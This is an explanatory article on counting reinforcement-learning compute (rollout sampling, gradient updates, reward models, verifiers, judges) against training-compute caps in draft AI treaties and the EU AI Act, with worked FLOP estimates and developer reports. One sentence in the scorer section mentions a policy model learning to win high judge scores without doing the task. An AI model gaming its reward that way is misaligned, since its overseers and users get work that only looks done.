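# Do reinforcement-learning rollouts, reward models and verifiers count toward a training-compute cap?

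## What happens in a reinforcement-learning run, and what does a compute cap measure?

A training-compute cap forbids training an AI model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Draft treaties on advanced AI include such caps because the number of operations that go into a model is a rough guide to how capable it will be. Applying a cap requires knowing which operations count as training. That used to be fairly easy, since nearly all of them went into one very large computation over a body of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes it harder because it has three steps that all use computation, and only the last changes the model. The model generates many answers to a task, other programs or models score the answers, and software then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

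### Counting operations

Compute is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Computers store most of the numbers in an AI model as floating-point numbers, a kind of scientific notation with some significant digits and an exponent. A FLOP is a single calculation on such numbers, such as one multiplication. The definition in the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is a little wider. It covers "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving these numbers, so on a literal reading, storing one in a variable counts too.

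Total compute is measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, in a week would take about 53,000 such chips, and more in practice because real workloads fall short of a chip's peak speed.

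Chips can also calculate with shorter numbers, which is faster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would count raw operations or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would therefore get no extra operations under the limit.

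A compute cap counts operations, although the worry is about what the finished model can do. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before its developer trains it. A developer can estimate the operations beforehand. Heim and Koessler base the link to capability on scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, has been found to vary with the operations spent on training. More operations go with lower loss, and lower loss tends to go with greater capability. The count is also easy to make, and a company that rents out chips can check it without learning the developer's secrets.

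Heim and Koessler still call training compute an imperfect proxy, useful as a first filter. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations needed for a given capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, and that the count leaves out how widely people use a model. The scaling laws that Heim and Koessler rely on relate performance to the operations of pre-training, the first large run on general data, and in 2024 the two advised regulators to count only that run. That count would leave out most RL, which normally belongs to post-training, meaning all the training that comes afterwards. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), RL and the compute used to run finished models have since become more important relative to pre-training.

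A cap bans training above a set amount of compute, whereas a reporting threshold gives the developer extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, but may continue training. US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, though *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the order as revoked. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes both kinds of limit. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³, and it requires developers to report runs of 10²² FLOP or more in advance and get inspectors' approval. These limits are low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, would have exceeded the training cap, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use.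 *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals. Four of them name a number, and the outright bans among those start between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

The counting rule matters more for a cap than for a reporting threshold. A counting error near a reporting threshold can mean that a regulator receives one notification too few or too many, and that the developer avoids or takes on the attached duties by mistake. Near a cap, the choice of what to count can decide whether the run is legal.

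### One RL step on one problem

An RL run trains a model called the policy model. Like other language models, it consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Suppose the task is to add up the integers from 1 to 100, for which the right answer is 5050.

The training software puts the question to the policy model several times. It picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the answers can differ. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and running the model to produce rollouts is called rollout sampling. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) puts the number of rollouts per question at anywhere from a few to hundreds. In this example there are four, and their final answers are 5050, 4950, 5000 and 5050.

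Next comes the scoring. A few lines of ordinary code can compare each result with 5050, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The software then turns the scores into advantages, which express how much better or worse a rollout did than one would have expected. In GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, the expectation is simply the average of the group:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

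The four rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the two right answers get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones −1. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the update apart from a regularising term (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025), though the chips would still have done the sampling.

An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gets the expected score from a second model, the value function or critic, which predicts the score that a partial rollout will end with. Developers train the critic alongside the policy model, so it needs its own updates. GRPO has no critic, which saves memory and has made it popular among open-source developers, but Patel and AJ expect the large laboratories to keep using their own variants of PPO.

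The last step is the gradient update. The software calculates which direction to move each parameter to make the tokens of the +1 rollouts more likely and those of the −1 rollouts less likely, then moves it a little that way. Both algorithms limit how far the model changes. They divide each token's probability under the model being updated by its probability under the model that generated the rollout. Once this ratio has moved past a margin in the desired direction (20% is a common setting), the token stops contributing to the update. The cycle then repeats with other questions. In practice, each step handles a large batch of questions together.

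### The scorers

The scorer in this example was a program check, meaning ordinary software that determines whether a rollout succeeded. Program checks, which also include unit tests for computer code and checkers for formal proofs, are not trained.

Much of what developers want from a model, such as a well-written letter or sound medical advice, has no such check, so another model has to score it. This reward model is traditionally trained on people's preferences between answers, so that its output stands in for human judgement. It is trained separately, with its own data and gradient updates. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) sorts post-training methods by how answers are scored, with a learned judge in preference tuning and a program in "RL with verifiable rewards".

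A learned verifier has a narrower task: it checks whether an answer or a step of reasoning is correct or meets stated requirements. Developers train these too, sometimes with RL. For *AdvancedIF* (2025), a project on following instructions, researchers trained a verifier first on worked examples and then by RL. The RL stage raised its agreement with human graders from an F1 score of 0.656 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect agreement. *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a small verifier that learns to imitate a larger one, again with an RL stage. In such cases, developers train the main run's scorer with a smaller RL run that has its own rollouts, scores and updates.

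A judge model is an existing language model that developers prompt to grade rollouts, without training it further. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes how its verdicts become one score. Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria with positive weights for things the answer should do and negative weights for things it should avoid. The judge answers yes or no on each criterion. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, an answer that meets all three criteria scores (5 + 3 − 2) ÷ 8, or 0.75. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), most projects use a single fixed model as the judge. Training that model also took operations, but earlier and for other purposes.

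Developers also combine scorers. The reward in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) weights a judge model's scores and a rule-based program's results nine to one. The program anchors the reward, since a policy model can learn to produce answers that the judge scores highly without doing the task.

### Forward and backward passes

A forward pass takes a text through the model from the first layer to the last and produces probabilities for the next token. A backward pass starts from the objective at the output and works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which is how much the objective would change if each parameter changed. Sampling needs only forward passes, while an update needs both. *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that an update's forward pass must also keep intermediate results for the backward pass.

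The chips also process tokens differently when generating a rollout than when updating the model. The probability of each token depends on the question and on every token before it, so the model has to generate a rollout one token at a time. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore takes about 10,000 small passes. By the time of the update the whole rollout exists, so the chips can process all its tokens in a single pass.

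Generation and updates use the hardware very differently. During generation, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every new token and does relatively little arithmetic per read, so memory access limits its speed, whereas arithmetic is the limit during an update. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes generation as memory-bound and training as compute-bound. A generating chip can therefore be busy for a long time while performing far fewer operations than its peak rate would suggest, and a cap in FLOP applies to the operations the chip actually performs.

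### Separate groups of chips

If sampling and gradient updates share the same chips, part of the hardware goes to waste, so developers often give each job its own group of chips. For example, RLAX, which Zhou and colleagues built at Apple to run on Google's TPU chips, has a trainer that performs the gradient updates, inference workers that do the sampling, and a separate verification service that does the scoring. A controller sends questions to the workers, forwards the rollouts to the verifiers and hands the scored rollouts to the trainer. The trainer puts each new version of the parameters on a parameter server, and the workers fetch them from there.

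In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. They used 512 TPUs for training and another 512 for rollouts. In 12 hours and 48 minutes, the model's pass@8 accuracy, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, rose by 12.8% on problems from 2025. Scoring hardly used these chips. Checking a maths answer takes tens of milliseconds on one CPU thread. A contest program may have to pass 10 to 100 tests with time limits of 1 to 10 seconds each, and those checks ran on a remote service in Amazon's cloud.

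How many chips each group needs depends on the run. The OrchestrRL measurements on a 14-billion-parameter model used 40 GPUs for generation and 32 for training. Zhou and colleagues kept their trainer at 512 TPUs and enlarged the worker group from 128 to 1,024. Rollout generation became eight times as fast, but the time per training step fell by a factor of only 3.6 because the trainer had become the bottleneck.

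Separating generation from training can leave machines idle. If the trainer accepts only rollouts from the newest version of the model, it has to wait while the workers generate, and the workers then wait for the trainer. *RolloutPipe* (2026) describes the same idleness in other systems. Zhou and colleagues reduce it by having the workers fetch only every sixteenth version of the parameters and letting the trainer accept rollouts up to 32 versions old. With this setup the average step took 45 seconds, compared with 75 under a limit of 16 versions. As a result, a rollout often comes from a slightly earlier version of the model than the one that learns from it, and the trainer discards some rollouts without using them.

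Besides sampling, scoring and updating, RLAX runs an extra forward pass. Before the training side uses the finished rollouts, it runs a copy of the older model over them to recompute their probabilities. This is needed because the update depends on precise probabilities, and the trainer's arithmetic rounds slightly differently from the workers'. The pass generates no text and changes no parameters.

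### What there is to count

A rule-maker who wants a total for an RL run has five candidates to include or leave out.

1. Sampling: the forward passes in which the policy model produces rollouts.
2. Gradient updates: the forward and backward passes that change the policy model's parameters, together with supporting work such as RLAX's extra forward pass.
3. Training the scorers: the updates to reward models, learned verifiers and critics, plus any sampling that this training requires.
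4. Running the scorers: the forward passes of reward models, verifiers, critics and judge models, and the execution of program checks.
5. Hosting the tasks: the computers that run the environment, which is whatever a rollout acts upon, such as a web browser, a virtual machine or a place to execute code. Patel and AJ report that most environments run on servers with ordinary processors and no GPUs. The EU's definition of a floating-point operation makes no distinction between kinds of chip.

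## How are the operations of an RL run split between generating answers and updating the model?

Two of the five items, sampling and gradient updates, run the policy model. If the trainer uses every sampled token once, sampling takes about a quarter of their combined operations. Papers on RL systems often state that generating answers makes up most of an RL run, which is usually true of chip time. Generation uses more operations than the updates only if the developer discards many of the samples, the software processes the same text repeatedly, or the training method largely avoids backward passes.

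### What one token costs

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying tables of parameters by the numbers that represent the text. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through a model with P parameters takes about 2P operations per token.

The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or about 4P per token. At each layer, it computes how the objective depends on the layer's inputs, which is used to compute gradients for the preceding layer, and how it depends on the layer's own parameters. Each of these computations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The forward and backward passes together therefore take about 6P operations per token. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) and *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), two papers on making RL more efficient, both use 2P for sampling and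 6P for an update.

P has to be the number of active parameters, because many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the blocks of parameters. The largest configuration in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on a model that operates computers, has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token. Using the total would make the estimate about 23 times too high.

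The estimate of 2P operations per token leaves out attention, in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. This work per token grows with the length of the text, so it matters for very long texts. *RSIMed* (2026), a paper on training medical models, gives the operations in a forward pass over T tokens as 2PT + 2LdT², where L is the number of layers and d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. For a model with 17 billion active parameters, 60 layers and a d of 4,096, the second term exceeds the first above about 69,000 tokens. The update also includes attention, so long rollouts raise the total without changing the split very much.

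Researchers disagree about which other passes to include. Many systems, such as RLAX, run an extra forward pass to recompute the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Some also run a frozen copy of the model, the reference model, and penalise the policy model for drifting too far from it. Each of these adds 2P. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10P per token with a reference model and 8P without one. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) also counts 10P, but with the recomputed probabilities instead of a reference model. A run with both takes 12P, which *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) allows for. Sampling is 25% of the operations at 8P, 20% at 10P and 17% at 12P. A critic would add 6P by the count in *Neural Thickets* (2026).

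Developers can do without both extra passes. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting open models to specialist research, describes recording each token's probability during sampling and using no reference model in the RL stages. Some accounts leave out too much, however. *BREAD* (2025) counts 6P per rollout token for RL and has no separate term for sampling, although the model has to generate a rollout before it can learn from it.

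### The share formula

Suppose that the policy model generates S tokens, that the trainer uses a share a of them, and that it puts each of those through the update e times. Sampling costs 2PS operations and the updates cost 6P × a × e × S. As a share of the two together, sampling is

2PS ÷ (2PS + 6PaeS) = 1 ÷ (1 + 3ae).

The model's size, P, and the number of tokens, S, cancel out, so the split depends only on ae, the average number of times a sampled token goes through an update. Sampling and updates take the same number of operations when ae is one third.

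For example, take a model with 100 billion active parameters that generates 1 trillion tokens. That token count is realistic for a large run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL run that produced over 100 million rollouts, which would come to 1 trillion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. Sampling takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP regardless of what happens to the samples afterwards. The compute for the updates depends on how the trainer uses the samples.

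| Use of the samples | Sampling (FLOP) | Updates (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Sampling's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, once | 2 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²³ | 25% |
| A quarter of them, once | 2 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 57% |
| A tenth of them, once | 2 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²³ | 77% |
| All of them, four times | 2 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 8% |

The run that uses a tenth of its samples would be within Scher and colleagues' post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP if inspectors counted only the updates, but would reach 2.6 times that limit if they also counted sampling.

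### Published operation counts

*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* describes training a model with about 4 billion parameters on maths problems using GRPO. With eight rollouts per question, the paper puts generation at 0.084 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the updates at 0.258 × 10¹⁸, so generation is 24.6% of the total. With 64 rollouts per question, the total was about eight times as large and generation was still 24.6%. Generation's share is just under 25% because the update processes the questions as well as the answers.

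The paper's own method adds a second training objective, so each rollout goes through two updates. Under the share formula, generation should then account for 14% of total operations, and the paper's figures give 13.8%.

These numbers are calculated from the 2P and 6P formulas, not measured on hardware, so they confirm only that the accounting is consistent. The experiments also used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The backward pass can skip the gradients for the frozen parameters, so the actual updates probably took fewer than 6P operations per token, and generation's share may have been closer to a third.

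Other methods deliberately change this split. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) describes a trainer that stores rollouts and trains on them again, so it generates fewer tokens than ordinary GRPO for the same amount of updating. *sGPO* (2026) instead adds generation. Before any training, the model answers every question eight times, at 2P per token, to reduce the amount of training, which takes up to 12P per token.

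Training only on correct answers can make sampling a much larger share of the compute. *Reuse your FLOPs* counts the compute used to sample a problem repeatedly until the model gets it right. If that takes 50 attempts of equal length, sampling uses 100P for each token of the correct solution. One update on that solution alone would then use 6P per token, making sampling 94% of the total.

Evolution strategies, an alternative to ordinary RL, have no backward pass, so every operation the policy model performs is a sampling operation. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the model, has each one generate answers, and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored well. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compares this method with GRPO on a model of about 3 billion parameters. The evolution runs generated 90,000 rollouts each and the GRPO run 19,200.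 GRPO still used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations, because each token took five times as many operations and its rollouts were longer. The number of rollouts alone is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a run uses.

### Discarded samples and repeated reading

Trainers leave samples out of model updates for several reasons. Some samples come from a version of the model that is too old. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that AReaL, which runs generation and training independently, discards rollouts that exceed its age limit. Other samples belong to GRPO groups in which every sample has the same score, so their advantages are all zero. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 80 methods, reports that this waste motivates a substantial part of the work on filtering questions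 and samples.

However, a useless sample lowers a only if the training software skips it. If the software runs a group with zero advantages through the update anyway, the chips still perform the 6P operations per token.

Sampling can also take the larger share of a run's operations when the model has to process the same text repeatedly. An agent that uses tools writes something, waits for a result, reads it and continues. Inference software normally stores its intermediate results for the text so far in the KV cache, so it only has to process the new tokens. If the cache is gone, it has to process the whole text again. Gholipour and colleagues include this repeated processing of a growing context in the overhead of rollouts with tools. According to He and colleagues, AReaL has a similar overhead because it gives its workers new parameters in the middle of a rollout and then has to rebuild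 the cache with them.

Reprocessing earlier turns can greatly increase sampling's share of the operations. Suppose a rollout has 20 turns of equal length and the software reprocesses all the text so far at every turn. The model then processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 turns' worth of text instead of 20. Sampling takes 21P operations for each token of the rollout, compared with 6P for one update, and makes up 78% of the total. With a working cache, its share would be 25%.

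### Chip time

Claims that generation dominates are often worded as claims about computation in general. *SortedRL* (2026) states that rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens can take "70% of the computational resources", but the 70% seems to be a share of time, because the passage begins by describing how long each stage takes.

Generation took most of the training time in measurements of runs with long answers. He et al. (Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance) trained 32-billion-parameter models using GRPO. With answers of up to 16,000 tokens, generation took 91% of the time for a maths model and 84% for a coding model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%.

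The figures are lower for smaller models and shorter answers. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% over the first 20 steps for a 7-billion-parameter model. For 1.5-billion-parameter models, *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four algorithms, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50%. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on short answers typical of a deployed product and 58% on answers with long reasoning.

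*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) shows how much the split of time depends on the length of the answers. For a model with 8 billion parameters, generation took 37% of the time in the first RL stage and 81% in the second, when the model's reasoning had grown longer. For a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, generation took 23% in the first stage, compared with 41% for training, and about 87% in the second. The split of operations would not change this way, because every extra token adds 2P operations to sampling and, if the trainer uses it once, 6P to the updates.

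The time share changes because memory access limits generation and leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. *LIMINAL* (2025), a modelling study of inference chips, estimates that 1% or less of those units' capacity is used when the chip generates only a few texts at once. In the experiments for *RAPID-Serve* (2026), generation ran about as fast with half of the GPU's computing resources as with all of them. *RPU* (2026) reports that an Nvidia H100 drew 90% of its rated power while reading a prompt and only 34% while generating, again with small batches.

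RL developers can do better than this by generating many rollouts at once, since the chip then reads the parameters once for the whole batch. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues found in *PipelineRL* that the output of a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 rose almost in proportion to batch size up to about 128 rollouts. In a few of the cases that *LIMINAL* covers, such as DeepSeek-V3 with large batches and short texts, arithmetic becomes the limit. The 1% figure is therefore too pessimistic for a well-run RL system, but generation is still unlikely to be as efficient as the update.

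Waiting for the slowest answers adds more time but no operations. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Garg and Li, 2025), a talk by two founders of Applied Compute, described a test with 40 arithmetic problems and 32 attempts at each. About 99% of the attempts finished within 40 seconds, and the last 1% took another 80 seconds. If training cannot start until the last attempt is done, most of the chips sit idle for two thirds of the 120 seconds. The same pattern appeared in a 64-GPU run reported by He et al., in which the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

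Speeding up generation can increase the number of operations. A method by He and colleagues guesses several tokens ahead from the model's earlier answers to the same question, then checks all the guesses in one forward pass. Wrong guesses also use operations, so the chips do more arithmetic in less time. This would lower a count based on chip time but raise a count of operations.

### How many chips each side gets

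When generation and training run on separate chips, the split varies a lot between projects. Beam used about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for four weeks, with 3.9 to 5.4 inference GPUs for every training GPU, so 80 to 84% of its GPUs ran inference. *Qwen-CUA* splits 512 GPUs equally between generation and training, and an equal split is also the default in *Part II* (2025), a paper on the training system ROLL Flash. Piché and colleagues used 48 GPUs for generation and 80 for training.

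These ratios alone are weak evidence of how operations were split. If Beam's inference chips ran only the policy model and both groups of chips reached the same fraction of their peak speed, then 80 to 84% of the operations were sampling. If Beam's trainer instead used each sample exactly once, sampling was 25% of the operations, and the inference chips performed arithmetic at a sixteenth to a twelfth of the training chips' speed. That is plausible for a workload limited by memory.

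The best division of GPUs can also change with the software. *AREAL-DTA* (2026) reports tests on eight GPUs with models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. AReaL ran fastest with two GPUs for rollouts and six for training. Its rollout software processed the shared beginnings of rollouts only once, but its trainer processed them again for every rollout. After the researchers changed the trainer to process them only once too, updates took less computation while generation was unchanged, and the best division became five GPUs for rollouts and three for training.

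### The two official ways of estimating a run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's architecture. A provider may use either, or another method, if it believes the result is accurate within 30% of the figure it reports.

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

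operations = number of chips × time in seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that the workload achieves. The method covers sampling if the provider includes the sampling chips, but a utilisation figure is hard to choose for sampling.

In the worked example where the trainer uses all samples once, the run takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose it runs on H100s, for which the European Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, with 5% utilisation during sampling and 40% during updates. Sampling then takes about 1.12 million GPU-hours and updates about 420,000, so sampling accounts for 73% of the chip time but 25% of the operations. Multiplying each phase's chip time by the peak speed and that phase's utilisation gives the right total. Using 50% for both phases, the utilisation in the Commission's own examples,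 would give about 2.75 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times too high.

The GPU utilisation figure in monitoring tools does not solve this, because it measures the fraction of time in which the GPU is doing anything at all, including waiting for memory (*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, 2026). More detailed counters can also mislead. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) finds that for generation with small batches, a reading of arithmetic throughput can overstate the useful matrix arithmetic by 8 to 64 times. A provider who put such a reading into the formula could report far more operations for sampling than the model needed.

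The architecture method needs no chip data. For some large language models that are not mixtures of experts, the European Commission gives the approximation

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

This formula comes from pre-training, where each token goes through one forward and one backward pass each time it is used in training. Pre-training has no separate generation step, so the formula has no term for one. Applied to the same RL run, it gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP and leaves out the 2 × 10²³ FLOP used for sampling. For the run that trains on a tenth of its samples, it gives 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a quarter of the true total, because the discarded tokens are never used for training.

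The more general version of the formula causes a different problem. In the text, the European Commission multiplies the number of full passes by the number of operations in a full pass, but the equation printed below it uses the number of forward passes. The two counts are equal in pre-training, but sampling consists entirely of forward passes. Someone who followed the equation literally would count 6P operations per sampled token, three times the actual number, and arrive at 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

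A provider can correct the architecture method by adding 2P operations for every sampled token, as *Reuse your FLOPs* does. Under the guidelines, providers should similarly count the forward passes that generated non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples.

Whether the omission exceeds the 30% margin depends on RL's share of total training compute. If RL were all of the training and the trainer used every sample once, a provider reporting 6 × 10²³ operations would be off by a third of the reported figure, just outside the margin. If the total also included a large pre-training run, the same omission could fall within the margin.

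## How large is reinforcement learning next to the rest of a model's training?

In accounts that developers published in 2025 and 2026, RL's share of training ranges from about 1% to more than 80%. Some of that range reflects real differences between projects, and the rest comes from how the developers counted. Some report operations and others chip time, and several leave out the first large pre-training run because another company did it.

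### Thomson Reuters' count

Thomson Reuters' report *Thomson*, from August 2026, gives the most detailed account. The company further trained two openly available Qwen models for legal, tax and journalistic work, and applied the European Commission's hardware method to each stage of that training. Every stage ran on Nvidia B200 GPUs, each with an assumed peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

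The larger model, Thomson-1.0-Large, first went through continued pre-training (ordinary pre-training on additional text), then preference tuning, in which it learned from pairs of a better and a worse answer. RL came last, in two stages. In the first, the model answered in a single step. In the second, it worked through long research tasks over many turns, calling tools and reading documents. A separate group of 32 GPUs ran judge models throughout both stages.

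| Stage | GPUs | Hours | Assumed utilisation | FLOP | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 284 | 85% | 2.50 × 10²³ | 54% |
| Preference tuning (two stages) | 64 | 16 | 66% | 5.4 × 10²¹ | 1% |
| RL stage 1, training | 208 | 64 | 35% | 3.76 × 10²² | 8% |
| RL stage 1, judges | 32 | 64 | 35% | 5.80 × 10²¹ | 1% |
| RL stage 2, training | 224 | 137 | 56% | 1.40 × 10²³ | 30% |
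| RL stage 2, judges | 32 | 137 | 56% | 2.00 × 10²² | 4% |
| Total | | | | 4.60 × 10²³ | |

The four RL rows add up to 2.03 × 10²³ FLOP, or 44% of the total. Judges account for about 13% of the RL compute. For the smaller model, Thomson-1.0-Small, the total is 1.63 × 10²³ FLOP, and RL is 48% of it. Judges make up about 20% of its RL compute because the company reserved the same 32 GPUs for judging but used fewer GPUs for the rest of RL.

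The report does not specify whether the rows labelled "training" include rollout sampling, but its list of cluster configurations suggests that they do. For the large model, it lists 128 GPUs for policy training and 80 for rollout generation, which add up to the 208 in the first RL stage. The small model's first RL stage used 96 GPUs, which matches the 64 listed for policy training plus 32 for generation (four engines of eight GPUs each, though the list gives the total for generation as 16, apparently a misprint). So the RL figures very probably cover sampling, gradient updates and running the judges, with sampling and gradient updates combined into one number.

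The count omits some of the compute behind the finished model. The largest omission is the training of the Qwen base model, so the 44% is RL's share of only the compute Thomson Reuters added. RL's share of all the compute that went into the model is much smaller. If the base model had taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a figure chosen only for illustration, RL would be about 6% of the whole. The count also omits the generation of synthetic training data, although the report describes a large pipeline for producing it, and any judging by outside services, which the training system could call instead of its own judges.

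### The effect of the utilisation figures

Thomson Reuters estimated the large model's utilisation from measurements on the small one. The RL measurements varied a lot, at 35% with a spread of 16.5 percentage points in the first stage and 56% with a spread of 19.3 in the second. RL would be 33% of the large model's total if both figures were too high by their full spread, and 52% if both were too low by the same amounts. The report also applies the RL utilisation to the judge GPUs, although judging is inference and probably achieves lower utilisation.

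Thomson Reuters' utilisation figures are also high. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training and 5 to 20% for RL. They put RL lower because it consists largely of inference. Their appendix gives an even lower range for RL, 1 to 10%. Thomson Reuters' 85% for continued pre-training is more than twice the top of their pre-training range. This may be because the company used the inflated GPU utilisation reading from monitoring tools, but its compute section does not explain how it took the measurements.

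The midpoints of Denain and Wu's main ranges are 25% for the earlier stages and 12.5% for RL. Applying them to Thomson Reuters' GPU-hours lowers the total from 4.6 × 10²³ to about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. RL's share hardly changes, at 40%, because the figures for RL and the earlier stages both shrink. Using the midpoint of the appendix's range for RL instead lowers the share to about 23%.

For a cap, the absolute amount of compute matters more than the share. By Thomson Reuters' own figures, the RL stages alone reach twice the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues. At 12.5% utilisation, they come to 5 × 10²² FLOP, half the limit. The same chips running for the same hours could fall above or below the limit depending on a utilisation figure that the developer estimated from another model.

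### Developers who report GPU-hours

Most other developers who publish RL compute report it in GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. *CantoneseLLM v2* (September 2026) and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026) describe models for particular languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the hours for R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by RL before R1. DeepSeek built both on its earlier model V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives V3's reported training time as 2.8 million GPU-hours. The table also includes Thomson-1.0-Large, with its compute converted to GPU-hours.

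| Model | RL (GPU-hours) | Other training counted (GPU-hours) | RL's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, two models | 1,697 | 327 | 84% |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 50,504 | 37,339 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 101,000 | 2,800,000 | 3.5% |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | 763 | 52,456 | 1.4% |

Of these four accounts, only DeepSeek's includes the original pre-training. The others start from an existing model, so their "other training" is whatever the developer did to adapt it. For the Cantonese models, continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) and preference tuning together took only 327 GPU-hours. The Indic model took about 35,000 GPU-hours of continued pre-training and another 17,000 of supervised fine-tuning. Its RL run ended after 40 steps, while the second RL stage of the Cantonese models ran for 300 to 400, so a developer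 can produce a reasoning model with hardly any RL of its own.

RL accounts for 57% of Thomson-1.0-Large's GPU-hours but 44% of its FLOP, because the assumed utilisation is lower during RL. The Cantonese models' developers published no utilisation figures. If RL ran at half the utilisation of the other stages in those models, its 84% share of GPU-hours would correspond to about 72% of FLOP.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the estimate of one fifth

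A 2025 newsletter post on compute thresholds, by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's AI Policy Perspectives, estimates in a footnote that R1-Zero's RL used one fifth as much compute as the pre-training of its base model, V3. DeepSeek's reported figures suggest a smaller share. The RL ran on 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, which is 3.6% of V3's GPU-hours.

Different units cannot explain the gap. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimates V3's training at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using a general cost model. A fifth of that is 5.8 × 10²³. Denain and Wu give the H800 a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 512 of them running perfectly for 198 hours would perform

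512 × 198 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

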